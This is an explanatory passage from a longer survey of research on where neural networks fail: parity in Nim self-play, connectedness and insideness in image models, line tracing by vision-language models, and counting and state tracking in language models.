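Parity is especially vulnerable to wrong labels because the correct ones contain so little usable signal. Zhou and Riis studied this effect outside the game in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), and report that a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network to guessing on strings of moderate length. In a game, the damage also spreads to later training data, because a poor network misdirects the search and the next network trains on the results.

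### How strong is the case against the networks?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position. On the five-heap board, the table's policy reached 80% accuracy, about twice as high as the network's. So self-play produces enough information to learn good moves on this board, but the network fails to generalise from it. The table's value estimates were no better than the network's.

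The second experiment changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which the same program learned within ten rounds of training. This shows that the code and the board encoding work, but it is weak evidence about parity in particular. The new strategy is the same in every position, so the network hardly has to read the board, and any other difficult rule might have caused the same contrast between the two experiments.

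Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM because it can in theory compute parity exactly, so their results are better evidence that training failed to find the rule than that the network had the "representational bottleneck" they describe. The encoding made the rule harder to find, since the network had to count each heap and convert the count to binary before computing any parity. They acknowledge that they did not search widely for better settings or architectures, and a network that ignores the order of the heaps, for example, might do better. They also say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

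The results also do not transfer directly to Go or chess, where part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning. In Nim, a single hidden heap can make the others useless for judging who is winning. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) presents the work as a guide to where self-play struggles and does not dispute self-play's achievements in chess and Go.

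### Showing the network the previous position

Riis found a way to avoid most of the parity calculation. If a player has just made the nim-sum zero and the opponent changes one heap from $a$ to $b$, the new nim-sum depends only on $a$ and $b$. A network that receives both the previous and the current position can therefore identify the change and look for a move that returns the nim-sum to zero.

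In the earlier example, the opponent faces heaps of 1, 4 and 5. Suppose they reduce the 5 to 2, which changes all three binary digits, from 101 to 010. The reply must also change all three digits of some heap, and must make that heap smaller. Reducing the 4 to 3 does this, since 100 becomes 011. The heaps are then 1, 3 and 2, and the nim-sum is zero again.

Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and a million examples, 80% of them for training. In each example, a perfect player had made the nim-sum zero and an opponent had then moved at random. The labels gave all the winning replies. Two networks had the same basic design, with two hidden layers of 256 units, but one received only the current position and the other also received the position before the opponent's move. The network with both positions picked a winning move 99.998% of the time, and the network with only the current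 position did so about 8% of the time. Random legal moves would succeed about 7% of the time, since about ten of the roughly 140 legal moves win. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration page for this research, likewise describes the single-position network as staying near chance.

Even with the extra input, the network learned in stages. After 23 passes through the data, its accuracy was about 54%. Of its 46,206 wrong moves on the test set at that point, all but two were wrong only in the last binary digit of the change. The network had learned the other three digits almost perfectly but needed many more passes to learn the last, and nobody has explained why.

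Despite the 99.998% result, the remedy is limited because it assumes that the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. It can protect a winning position but can't find the first winning move on an unfamiliar board, so it is more useful to a champion than to an expert. The comparison also comes from a single training run with perfect labels and no self-play. Riis proves that a single position isn't enough for a restricted kind of shallow network, in which a few inputs are always sufficient to activate a unit. But the networks in the experiments don't have that restriction, so the proof doesn't explain why they failed.

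Another of Riis's methods gets the parity from simulated games. If both players always remove one counter, the first player takes the last counter exactly when the total number of counters is odd. The winner therefore gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Similar policies that remove two, four or eight counters whenever possible give the other digits.

Riis trained a network to imitate all four policies and tested it on 2,000 positions, half of them winning. The first policy alone detected 53.6% of the winning positions, close to the 53.3% expected because eight of the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums are odd. Together, the four policies, used in turn, classified all 2,000 positions correctly. But two of the imitated policies gave the right result in only about 74% of positions, so the perfect score doesn't show that the network could recover every digit.

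A recurrent network could also read the heaps one at a time and update the nim-sum after each, much like a scratchpad for parity. Riis shows that a simple update rule is enough but did not train a network to find it. Riis leaves to future work the harder test of whether a network can learn any of these methods through self-play without being shown them.

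## Can image models tell what is connected or enclosed?

Image networks can learn to tell what is connected or enclosed, but with ordinary training they often learn rules that fail on unfamiliar shapes. Models that read both images and text were bad at following lines in 2025. By 2026 the best could usually follow a line with plenty of space around it, but they often lost track of it where another line crossed it or ran close by.

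### Two circles and a dashed line

*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) adapted a task from psychology called Pathfinder. Each image is 150×150 pixels and contains two long, curving dashed lines among several shorter ones. Two small circles mark either both ends of one long line or one end of each long line. The network must determine whether a line joins the circles. A small window around either circle shows the end of a dashed line whether or not the circles are joined, so it doesn't reveal the answer.

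The task came in three versions, with long lines of 6, 9 or 14 dashes. Each version had 900,000 training images and 100,000 test images. Linsley and colleagues compared feedforward networks, which pass the image once through a fixed series of layers, with recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to its own output.

The plain convolutional networks needed more layers as the lines grew longer. Those with one main layer beat chance only on lines of 6 dashes, and most of those with three also managed 9 dashes. Only one five-layer design came close to solving 14 dashes, and it learned slowly. Among much deeper residual networks, the one with 152 layers solved all three versions, but those with 18 and 50 layers did not.

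A single recurrent layer also solved all three, with about a thousandth as many weights as the 152-layer network. It needed more steps for longer curves (four for 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14). People also take longer to answer when the two ends are further apart along the curve.

Three feedforward designs built to label every pixel of an image also learned the task, but they had 200 to 400 times as many weights as the recurrent layer. One of them, U-Net, learned it almost as quickly as the recurrent layer did. The failures of the smaller residual networks are weak evidence about what such networks can represent, because they had only four passes through the training images. A shortage of relevant examples can't explain these failures, since every image required the network to follow a line.

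### The same picture as a string of pixels

Long Range Arena, a set of tests for networks that read long inputs, turned Pathfinder into a sequence task. The network receives the pixels row by row, with no indication that they form a picture. The basic version has 1,024 pixels. The long version, Path-X, has 16,384, so two pixels that touch vertically are 128 places apart in the sequence.

The first transformers failed completely on Path-X. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, list the original results: a standard transformer scored 71.4% on the basic version, but it and seven variants stayed at chance on Path-X. Then S4, a state-space model, reached 96.4%. It reads the pixels $u_n$ in order and keeps a running memory $x_n$, from which it computes an output $y_n$:

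$$x_n = A\,x_{n-1} + B\,u_n, \qquad y_n = C\,x_n$$

A pixel $k$ places back affects the output through $C A^k B$. S4 starts training with weights chosen to make this influence fade slowly, so distant pixels can affect the output from the beginning.

After the transformers failed, Amos and colleagues changed the training rather than the architecture. They hid half the pixels in the task's training images, trained the network to fill them in, and then trained it on the yes-or-no labels as before. They added no other data.

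| Network | Training | Accuracy on Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | labels only | chance |
| Transformer of similar size | hidden pixels, then labels | 87.7% |
| Larger transformer | labels only | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer | hidden pixels, then labels | 93.0% |
| S4 | labels only | 96.4% |
| S4 | hidden pixels, then labels | 96.9% |

The original transformer's design evidently allowed a good solution that the usual training had not found. A larger transformer with a newer way of encoding positions reached 84.7% without pretraining, from labels alone. Architecture still mattered somewhat, since S4 stayed about four points ahead of the best transformer. But S4's accuracy also depended on training, and pretraining raised it from 67.8% to 87.1% on an even longer version of the task with 65,536 pixels.

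The gains remained when both methods used the same total computing, so longer training does not fully explain them. A more likely reason is that hidden pixels give the network much more to learn from. To complete a broken dash, it has to learn which pixels are neighbours and how a line continues, while a yes-or-no label gives it one bit per image.

### Inside or outside a closed curve

A ring in Go encloses part of the board, and determining which part is a separate problem. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) gave networks 42×42 images of a single closed curve and had them label every pixel off the curve as inside or outside. They first showed that networks of practical size can represent two general methods for doing this.

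One way to tell whether a pixel is inside a closed curve is to draw a ray from the pixel to the right edge of the image and count how often it crosses the curve. The pixel is inside if the count is odd, so this test of enclosure is a test of parity. Because the curve can touch the ray without crossing it, the method counts only the places where the curve covers both a pixel on the ray and the pixel directly below it. For a ring around the border of a 6×6 square, the count is 1 from a point in the middle and 2 from a point to the left of the ring. A feedforward network with about eight layers can do this for a 42×42 image. Some of its filters skip pixels, so their reach can double from layer to layer.

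The other method colours in the area outside the curve. It starts at the border of the image, then repeatedly spreads the colour to neighbouring pixels and removes any that lands on the curve. A recurrent network needs only one 3×3 filter for this, however large the image, but it may need many steps.

Networks given standard training learned neither method. Villalobos and colleagues trained several thousand networks on each family of curves, with 95,000 images per family. Three designs labelled nearly every image correctly when the test curves came from the training family but failed on other families. Training on two families did not reliably help with a third. Inside one feedforward network, some units responded to close parallel lines and others to the open space in the middle of a spiral. These features helped with the training curves but don't determine what is inside a curve in general.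 One recurrent network learned to spread colour from the curve in both directions but not to stop the colour at the curve.

Two other designs could also represent a general method but did not fit even their training images. Standard training on this problem therefore left some networks with no good rule and others with a shortcut.

Recurrent networks did better when trained on smaller images. Villalobos and colleagues trained them on random curves in images of about 14×14 or 18×18 pixels, then ran them for more steps on the 42×42 images. These networks labelled at least 80% of the images in every family without error. Networks trained on full-size images of the same random curves did so for less than 40% of the images in two of the families. The team examined the successful networks step by step and found that they had learned the colouring method.

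Training a recurrent network means tracing each error back through all its steps, which becomes harder as the number of steps grows. Small images need few steps, so they are easier to train on. The network can then apply what it learned to large images, because each step uses only neighbouring pixels. The training images can't be too small, or they contain too little variety. The method is also slow on complicated curves, since the colour advances one pixel per step.

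### Drawing the answer first

In *Chain-of-Sketch*, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) made the connectedness task harder by drawing the puzzle of telling one cycle from two as a picture. They also used pictures of tangled strings and mazes. They trained vision transformers with up to 632 million weights on a million images per task. With only a yes-or-no label for each image, none of the models did better than chance.

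They then trained the networks to produce a coloured-in picture as well as the answer. For a maze, the picture shows everything reachable from the start. Large enough networks now learned most of the tasks. Although the training pictures showed only the finished colouring, the networks first learned to colour the starting point, then extended the colour a little further at each stage of training. A partly correct picture has a lower error than an empty one, so partial progress reduces the error in a way it doesn't with a yes-or-no label.

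A recurrent version drew the colouring in several steps, each based only on the previous picture. It learned with smaller networks and generalised much better, scoring 99.8% on mazes with longer paths than those in training, against 54.4% for a network that drew the finished picture in one step. But people had to supply the intermediate steps, as with the text scratchpads for parity.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested how much of an image a network needs. A pretrained vision transformer still recognised many objects in photographs when 90% of each image was hidden. On the cycle puzzle with 12 points, it learned nothing when 30% or more of the image was hidden. If a network needs so little of an ordinary photograph, it can become very good at recognising objects without learning to follow anything across the whole image.

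### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model combines an image network, usually a vision transformer, with a language model that reads the image network's output along with a question. Such models can write out intermediate steps, so they aren't limited to a single pass. They generally answer questions about lines and mazes without special training on the test.

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, showed models a circuit diagram and asked which component a particular wire led to. In the hardest variant, all the wires were the same colour. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 27% right on 125 diagrams. Guessing would give about 16%, since each diagram had between four and ten components. The only human evaluator scored 99.5% on a slightly easier variant with five wire colours.

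Every model but one did better when each wire had its own colour, which lets a model match the two ends without following the wire. When the wires were all the same colour, each extra crossing cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of answering correctly by about 41%. This would be expected if the model traces wires unreliably, but Berman and Deng couldn't rule out that it uses a more sophisticated shortcut.

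*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tests models on the topology of maze-like patterns. The easiest images were 29×29 pixels and fell into three classes. The models chose from five descriptions, two of which were never correct. Seven models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12% and 33%. Each model gave almost the same mix of answers for all three classes, so the image had little or no effect on its answer.

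Zhou and colleagues noticed that stronger reasoning models scored lower than weaker ones from the same company, and suggest that reasoning may interfere with perception, but their data provide little evidence for this. If a model ignores the picture, its score depends only on how often it picks one of the two descriptions that are never correct. The lowest scorer, o3, strongly favoured one of those two descriptions. The study also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how easily people can classify the patterns.

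### Scores in 2026

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, compared models with 16 adults on 388 visual puzzles of 22 types. On the puzzles that involve following something through a picture, adults averaged 94.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 43.4% and GPT-5.2 34.9%. The results varied a lot by type:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow tangled lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
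| Metro map | 91.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

There are fewer than 18 puzzles per type on average, so small differences mean little. Chen and colleagues also asked three image generators to draw solutions, and none solved a single maze. Drawing helped the networks in *Chain-of-Sketch* because they had trained on correct drawings for the task.

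*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tests whether models can follow a path made of straight segments. Each corner has a marker, and the model must list all the markers in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the full list right 82% of the time, GPT-5.4 78%, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 13%. Accuracy was fairly steady up to the first place where the path crossed itself, then fell sharply.

In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models also fail when no wires cross. They simplified Berman and Deng's circuits to remove crossings and overlaps, and put coloured dots along each wire. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Flash, listed the dots correctly for 76.7% of wires, and GPT-5.4 did so for 51.8%. These circuits may have been harder for GPT-5.4 than the paths in *TraversalBench* because the wires could bend between dots. In many of the errors, the model jumped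 to a neighbouring wire.

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of neighbouring lines by drawing a single spiral with eight dots and winding it more and more tightly, while keeping the length of the line the same.

| | Loosest spiral | Tightest spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

Doubling the resolution did not help much. On the tightest spiral, most models increasingly jumped to a dot in the same direction on the next turn outward. Crossings and tight spirals may both cause trouble because they put another plausible continuation next to the right one.

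Part of the problem arises before the language model receives the image network's output. In a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, Hong and colleagues tried to predict the colours of dots from the image network's values at the current dot. They could always recover that dot's own colour, but their accuracy for the next dot along the line was 57.0% when the line was alone and 36.6% when two others ran nearby. The model's own accuracy fell from 100% to 28%. Larger image networks did only slightly better on this test.

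Extra reasoning helps some models. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spiral by 55.5 points, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost, but the model used nearly seven times as many tokens as on the loosest spiral. On the tightest spiral, GPT-5.4 often stopped following the line and tried to work out the spiral's geometry from its rings. Most of the other models gained little. Instructions on how to trace a line barely helped any of the models, even though they could write sensible instructions.

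Petrova and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their hardest paths without extra lines nearby. GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons at length, answered only 60% of the time, but 95% of its answers were right. Overall, it got 57.5% right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The newest models in these tests date from mid-2026, so the scores don't show how well later ones can follow a line.

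### How much does this resemble the Go failure?

The results on closed curves most closely match the Go failure. The networks were nearly perfect on familiar curves and failed on unfamiliar ones, although they could have represented a general method. KataGo is likewise superhuman in ordinary games and unreliable on large rings. Both failures appeared only when researchers tested shapes that were rare or absent in training.

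The networks learned from very different data, however. Those trained on Pathfinder were given the correct answer about connectedness for each training image. KataGo's training never labels a group as connected or enclosed, and large rings are rare in its games. Vision-language models learn mostly from images paired with text, which probably describes what a picture contains much more often than which line leads where. A shortage of relevant examples is therefore a plausible cause of the failures in Go engines and vision-language models, but not in the networks that failed at Pathfinder.

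KataGo and vision-language models also make different mistakes. A vision-language model that jumps to the next turn of a spiral has lost track of the line. If Wu's explanation is right, KataGo follows the ring well enough but miscounts its liberties or eyes. KataGo's error depends on a closed loop, while the spirals and wires that vision-language models have trouble tracing are open lines with two ends. KataGo also receives the exact position of every stone, so it doesn't have to pick out a thin line from a picture.

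A network could therefore learn the colouring method perfectly and still misjudge a ring of stones in Go, because counting a liberty twice makes the total wrong, while colouring a pixel twice changes nothing. Recurrence gives a network more steps to follow a group, but it would also give a faulty count more steps to travel around the ring.

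## Why do language models miscount and lose track of long sequences?

Language models miscount for several separate reasons. They read chunks of text instead of letters, attention computes averages instead of totals, and a model has limited room to tally many kinds of item at once. The letter-counting mistakes of 2024 have mostly disappeared for ordinary words, and models track objects that change places much better when they reason in writing. But larger models and written reasoning have not removed the limit on plain counting, and in 2026 even the best models lost count of a long enough row of identical items.

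### Letters hidden inside tokens

In 2024, leading chatbots often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common chunks of characters, and replaces each with a number, so the model doesn't receive the letters of a word. The tokenizer might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned from other text that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's, and must then add those counts.

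*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven then-current models on words of 4 to 10 letters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. They were worse at finding a letter's position, locating its first occurrence 44% of the time and its last 32% of the time on average.

Tokenization explained less of the miscounting than many people expected. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with counting accuracy (−0.05 on average). Accuracy fell more clearly with the length of the word (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokenization mattered more when models had to locate a letter, which they did less accurately inside long tokens. However, all seven models took tokens as input, so the study can't show how well they would have counted with single letters as input.

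Small models did much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and that those from the Gemma and Qwen families nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1". Their early layers did contain information about the right count, but the final layers suppressed it.

By November 2025, the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they could still make mistakes on misspelled and made-up words, and presents evidence that some models had trained on the strawberry question itself. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

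### Three in ten and thirty in a hundred

A list of 10 letters contains 3 a's, and a list of 100 letters contains 30. Suppose an attention layer represents each a by 1 and every other letter by 0, and weights all positions equally. It computes 3/10 = 0.3 for the first list and 30/100 = 0.3 for the second, so the result shows the share of a's but not their number.

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a transformer with no information about position can't distinguish an input from the same input written twice. For the same reason, it can't distinguish "10" from "1100", as *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) notes.

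One marked position is enough to recover the total. If the last item carries a mark, the average of that mark is 1/10 in the short list and 1/100 in the long one. Dividing the two averages gives the count:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.1}=3,\qquad \frac{0.3}{0.01}=30$$

Attention doesn't divide, so the feed-forward layer that follows it has to. The network can also attend only to the a's. Each a then gets a weight of 1/3 in the short list and 1/30 in the long one, and the feed-forward layer has to turn 1/3 into 3 and 1/30 into 30. This gets harder as the count grows:

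| Counts to tell apart | Attention weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.3333 and 0.2500 | 0.0833 |
| 30 and 31 | 0.03333 and 0.03226 | 0.00108 |
| 300 and 301 | 0.003333 and 0.003322 | 0.000011 |

In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same value. A network that stored a count only as its reciprocal in a single bfloat16 number would confuse 300 with 301, but it could avoid this by spreading the count over several numbers.

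The feed-forward layer also needs enough units, because it approximates the curve $1/x$ with straight segments, about one per unit. Yehudai and colleagues state that the number of units must grow in proportion to the input length. That is true if every count must be exact, but far fewer units are enough if the result only has to round to the right whole number. A straight segment between the points for counts $a$ and $b$ is off by at most $(\sqrt b-\sqrt a)^2$, so about 140 segments keep the error below $1/2$ for every count up to 10,000.

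### Too many kinds of item

Counting a's takes one tally, but a model may have to count many kinds of item. Its width is how many numbers it stores at each position. If the width is at least the number of kinds, each kind can have a separate number, and one attention layer can compute each kind's share of the sequence at the same time.

When a model's width is smaller than the number of kinds of token, the kinds have to share numbers. Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent four letters, with a as (1, 0), b as (0, 1), c as (−1, 0) and d as (0, −1). Five a's and five c's average to (0, 0), and so do five b's and five d's, so the counts can't be recovered from the average. Other choices of numbers could keep all the averages distinct, but on long inputs some would differ only by tiny amounts. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if there are at least twice as many kinds as numbers, counts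 read from such averages have errors of at least the order of $\sqrt n$ on some inputs of length $n$.

They also prove a lower bound on the size of a single attention layer that finds how often the most frequent item in a list occurs. If neither half of the list contains repeats, the highest count is 2 when the halves share an item and 1 when they don't, so the layer has to carry enough information about one half to compare it with the other. The product of its width, number of attention heads and bits per number must therefore grow with the length of the list or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. The argument doesn't extend to deeper networks, which can spread the information over many positions.

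In experiments, small transformers counted random items well when there were few kinds. As the number of kinds grew, the error rose until the networks did no better than always guessing the average count. Networks that were wider or had more layers or attention heads could handle more kinds before this happened, but they still failed eventually.

Training data matters too. Yehudai and colleagues asked four language models of two to four billion weights to count items without writing out any steps. Qwen 2.5, which had trained heavily on code and mathematics, and Phi 3.5, which had trained mostly on synthetic text, did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. All four got worse on longer lists. Yehudai and colleagues attribute this decline to the architecture rather than the data, but the four models differ in both, so comparing them can't settle the question.

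### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length

Some documents limit each line to a fixed number of characters, so a model predicting such text has to detect when a line is nearly full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks accurately.

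In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line has to break first. The model works this out in several steps:

1. The numbers that represent each token already reflect its length in characters.
2. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break. They multiply this by the average token length, about four characters, and correct the result if the tokens are unusually long or short. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.
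3. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the line is almost full.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write.

The heads in step 2 solve the averaging problem by using the last line break as a marked position. Each head attends mainly to the line break at the start of a line and spreads its attention over later tokens as the line gets longer, so the share left on the line break indicates how long the line is so far. Each head gives only a rough estimate, but the combined output of five first-layer heads explains 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads over two layers explain 97%.

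The model stores the count as a position along a winding curve in about six dimensions. If it used a single number for 150 different counts, neighbouring values would be too close together or the largest would be very large. A curve keeps neighbours apart without large values. It also lets an attention head rotate the curve of counts against the curve of line widths, so that a count of 42 lines up with a width slightly above 42. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

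Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. When they replaced the values for one count with those for another, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

The count is only approximate. A classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read it from the early layers was typically off by about five characters. Inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose also drew some heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. In listings of changes to computer code, these characters mark a place where a line count might restart. Most of the 180 character pairs the team tried had only a moderate effect. The team did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles uneven ones.

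The curve also doesn't extend far beyond familiar lengths. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how well a similar curve describes the counts inside a language model before extra training. The curve explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range went up to 300. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated the work on open models, reports that model size alone doesn't determine counting ability.

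Wrapped text is common in training data, and the character count starts again on every line. A model can therefore learn to count characters well within short lines without learning a method that works for any length.

### Counting past the training range

Children who understand counting can count to numbers they have never used. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether small transformers can do the same. They trained networks with one, two and four layers to give a running count of up to 50 items, then tested them on items 51 to 100.

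A network that has never produced "51" is unlikely to answer with it, so Chang and Bisk first added the plain number sequence to the training data. The networks learned to reproduce the sequence perfectly but still scored 0% on the longer counts. They then let the count start at any number, so if the starting number is 60, the first item is 61. This trained the network on every number up to 100, but never on counting more than 50 items at once.

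The results depended heavily on how the network represented position. The table shows the best accuracy of four-layer networks on longer sequences. In the last column, the network had to keep a separate count for each of ten symbols.

| Position code | Count from any start | Last digit only | Ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Fixed waves | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned for each position | 52% | 100% | 100% |
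| Single number | 84% | 12% | 98% |
| Rotary | 99% | 12% | 53% |

No position code worked for all three tasks. Rotary codes, which are common in current language models, did best at ordinary counting but failed at giving the last digit, even on the lengths used in training. They change how strongly positions attend to one another but not the contents that attention averages, so if all the items are identical, the average is the same whatever the attention weights are.

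These scores are upper bounds, because Chang and Bisk reported the best of five runs, measured at its best point. The 99% was also fragile, and the rotary network failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences.

Older recurrent networks did not have this problem. A single-layer LSTM counted perfectly on all the tasks, since it can add one to its memory after each item. The newer recurrent designs S4, Mamba and RWKV generalised much worse. A transformer can represent a count, as the averaging example shows, but the ones Chang and Bisk trained usually learned a method that worked only for lengths seen in training.

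### Tracking cups with a running memory

Recurrent networks should also be well suited to tracking five shuffled cups, which transformers of fixed depth probably cannot do. LSTMs train slowly because each step has to wait for the one before. Newer designs such as S4 multiply the old memory by a matrix $A$ and then add information from the next item. This update is linear, so computers can process the steps in parallel.

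What the network can track depends on $A$. S4 uses the same $A$ for every item. Mamba's $A$ depends on the item but only rescales each number in the memory separately, so both designs probably share the transformers' limit on five cups. Many designs also keep the scaling factors between 0 and 1. *M$^2$RNN* (2026) notes that this also rules out parity, for which the natural method is to multiply a number by −1 at every 1 in the input.

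DeltaNet, another linear design, can mix the numbers in its memory. Suppose the memory holds $p$ for the left cup and $q$ for the right one. One possible update is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1-\beta/2&\beta/2\\ \beta/2&1-\beta/2\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\beta=2$, this swaps $p$ and $q$. With $\beta=1$, both become $(p+q)/2$, and the memory no longer records which cup was which, so versions of DeltaNet that limit $\beta$ to 1 can't make the swap. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that the wider range of $\beta$ makes it possible both to compute parity and to track rearrangements.

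The change helps in practice, but mostly with few objects. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several such networks on sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested them on sequences of 512. Its new design beat an earlier one, KDA, by 21.8 percentage points with three objects and 12.8 with four. With all possible rearrangements of five objects, the gain was only 1.3 points, and every design had low accuracy. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps, but one update of this kind makes at most one swap. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a limit on what each layer can represent.

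A running memory of fixed size can also lose details. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that linear recurrent networks with the wider range clearly beat transformers at tracking rearrangements but are worse at recalling details from earlier text. A recurrent network can use only what its memory has kept, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to the earlier text.

### Where large models stood in 2026

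Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the shortest inputs on which GPT-5.2 makes a mistake when it answers without reasoning first. The model correctly judged whether the number of 1s was odd or even for all 30 strings of up to four bits, but said that 11000 has an odd number of 1s. It also accepted an 11-character string of brackets as balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number of brackets. In January 2026, the version that reasons before answering often made a similar mistake. Sato was searching for failures, so a single error doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong on strings of that length.

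In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ran a much larger test. They asked 205 models to count a row of identical items, such as a's separated by commas, without using tools. A model's counting limit is the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not. Every model with a measurable limit eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

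| Model | Limit without reasoning | Limit with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps in the table mean little. But Opus 4.6 counted more than three times as far as the newer Opus 5, a much larger difference. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. The study's newest models date from summer 2026, so later ones may do better.

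Larger models tend to have higher limits, but the median limit rose only from 35 items for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the amount of text a typical model can read at once grew about 80-fold.

The causes discussed above don't fully explain these limits. The rows contain only one kind of item and one separator, so the model doesn't need many tallies. The number of tokens per item also explains little, accounting for about 1% of the variation within a model. But the choice of symbols matters. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with the section sign (§). A method that counted items regardless of the symbols used would reach the same limit with both.

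Most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong answers just past its limit were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 tests with up to 479 items. It seems to store parts of the number separately and lose the hundreds first.

Dai and Fan could read the count from the early layers of six open models with a linear formula. Beyond each model's limit, the value from those layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the value from the last layer fell. The early layers therefore still contain some information about the total, but the model doesn't turn it into the right answer.

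Miscounting may affect how well models handle long tasks. Across 24 models, those with higher counting limits could also complete longer tasks on a benchmark from the research organisation METR, and the link remained after adjusting for general ability. Dai and Fan found this link by screening 66 benchmarks and stress that it doesn't show that long tasks depend on counting.

### What reasoning and code can repair

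In 77 models that Dai and Fan could test with and without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median counting limit, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with it. Reasoning did help 12 of 13 models track objects in a test where four objects repeatedly swapped places and the model had to give their final positions. With reasoning, the typical model could follow about 4.6 times as many swaps.

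Dai and Fan argue that written notes help a model only if it can tie them to a place in the text. When tracking objects that are being swapped, the model can write down where they are after each swap and then look for the next one. In a row of identical a's, a note that the count has reached 40 doesn't show which a is the 41st. A person would cross off each item with a pencil. A model could do something similar by copying the row and numbering the items, but the two models that Dai and Fan tested could copy such rows exactly only up to a few hundred items.

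The test may slightly understate what reasoning can do, because each answer was limited to 8,192 tokens and some models ran out. Quadrupling this limit for 16 of them added only about a dozen items to the typical count.

Code removes the problem if it can read the original text, since a one-line program counts any number of items exactly. Code is less reliable if the model first has to copy the text into the program. The copying errors in Dai and Fan's test occurred when the models passed the row to a tool. Sato adds that a model may not use a tool at all for a problem that looks easy.
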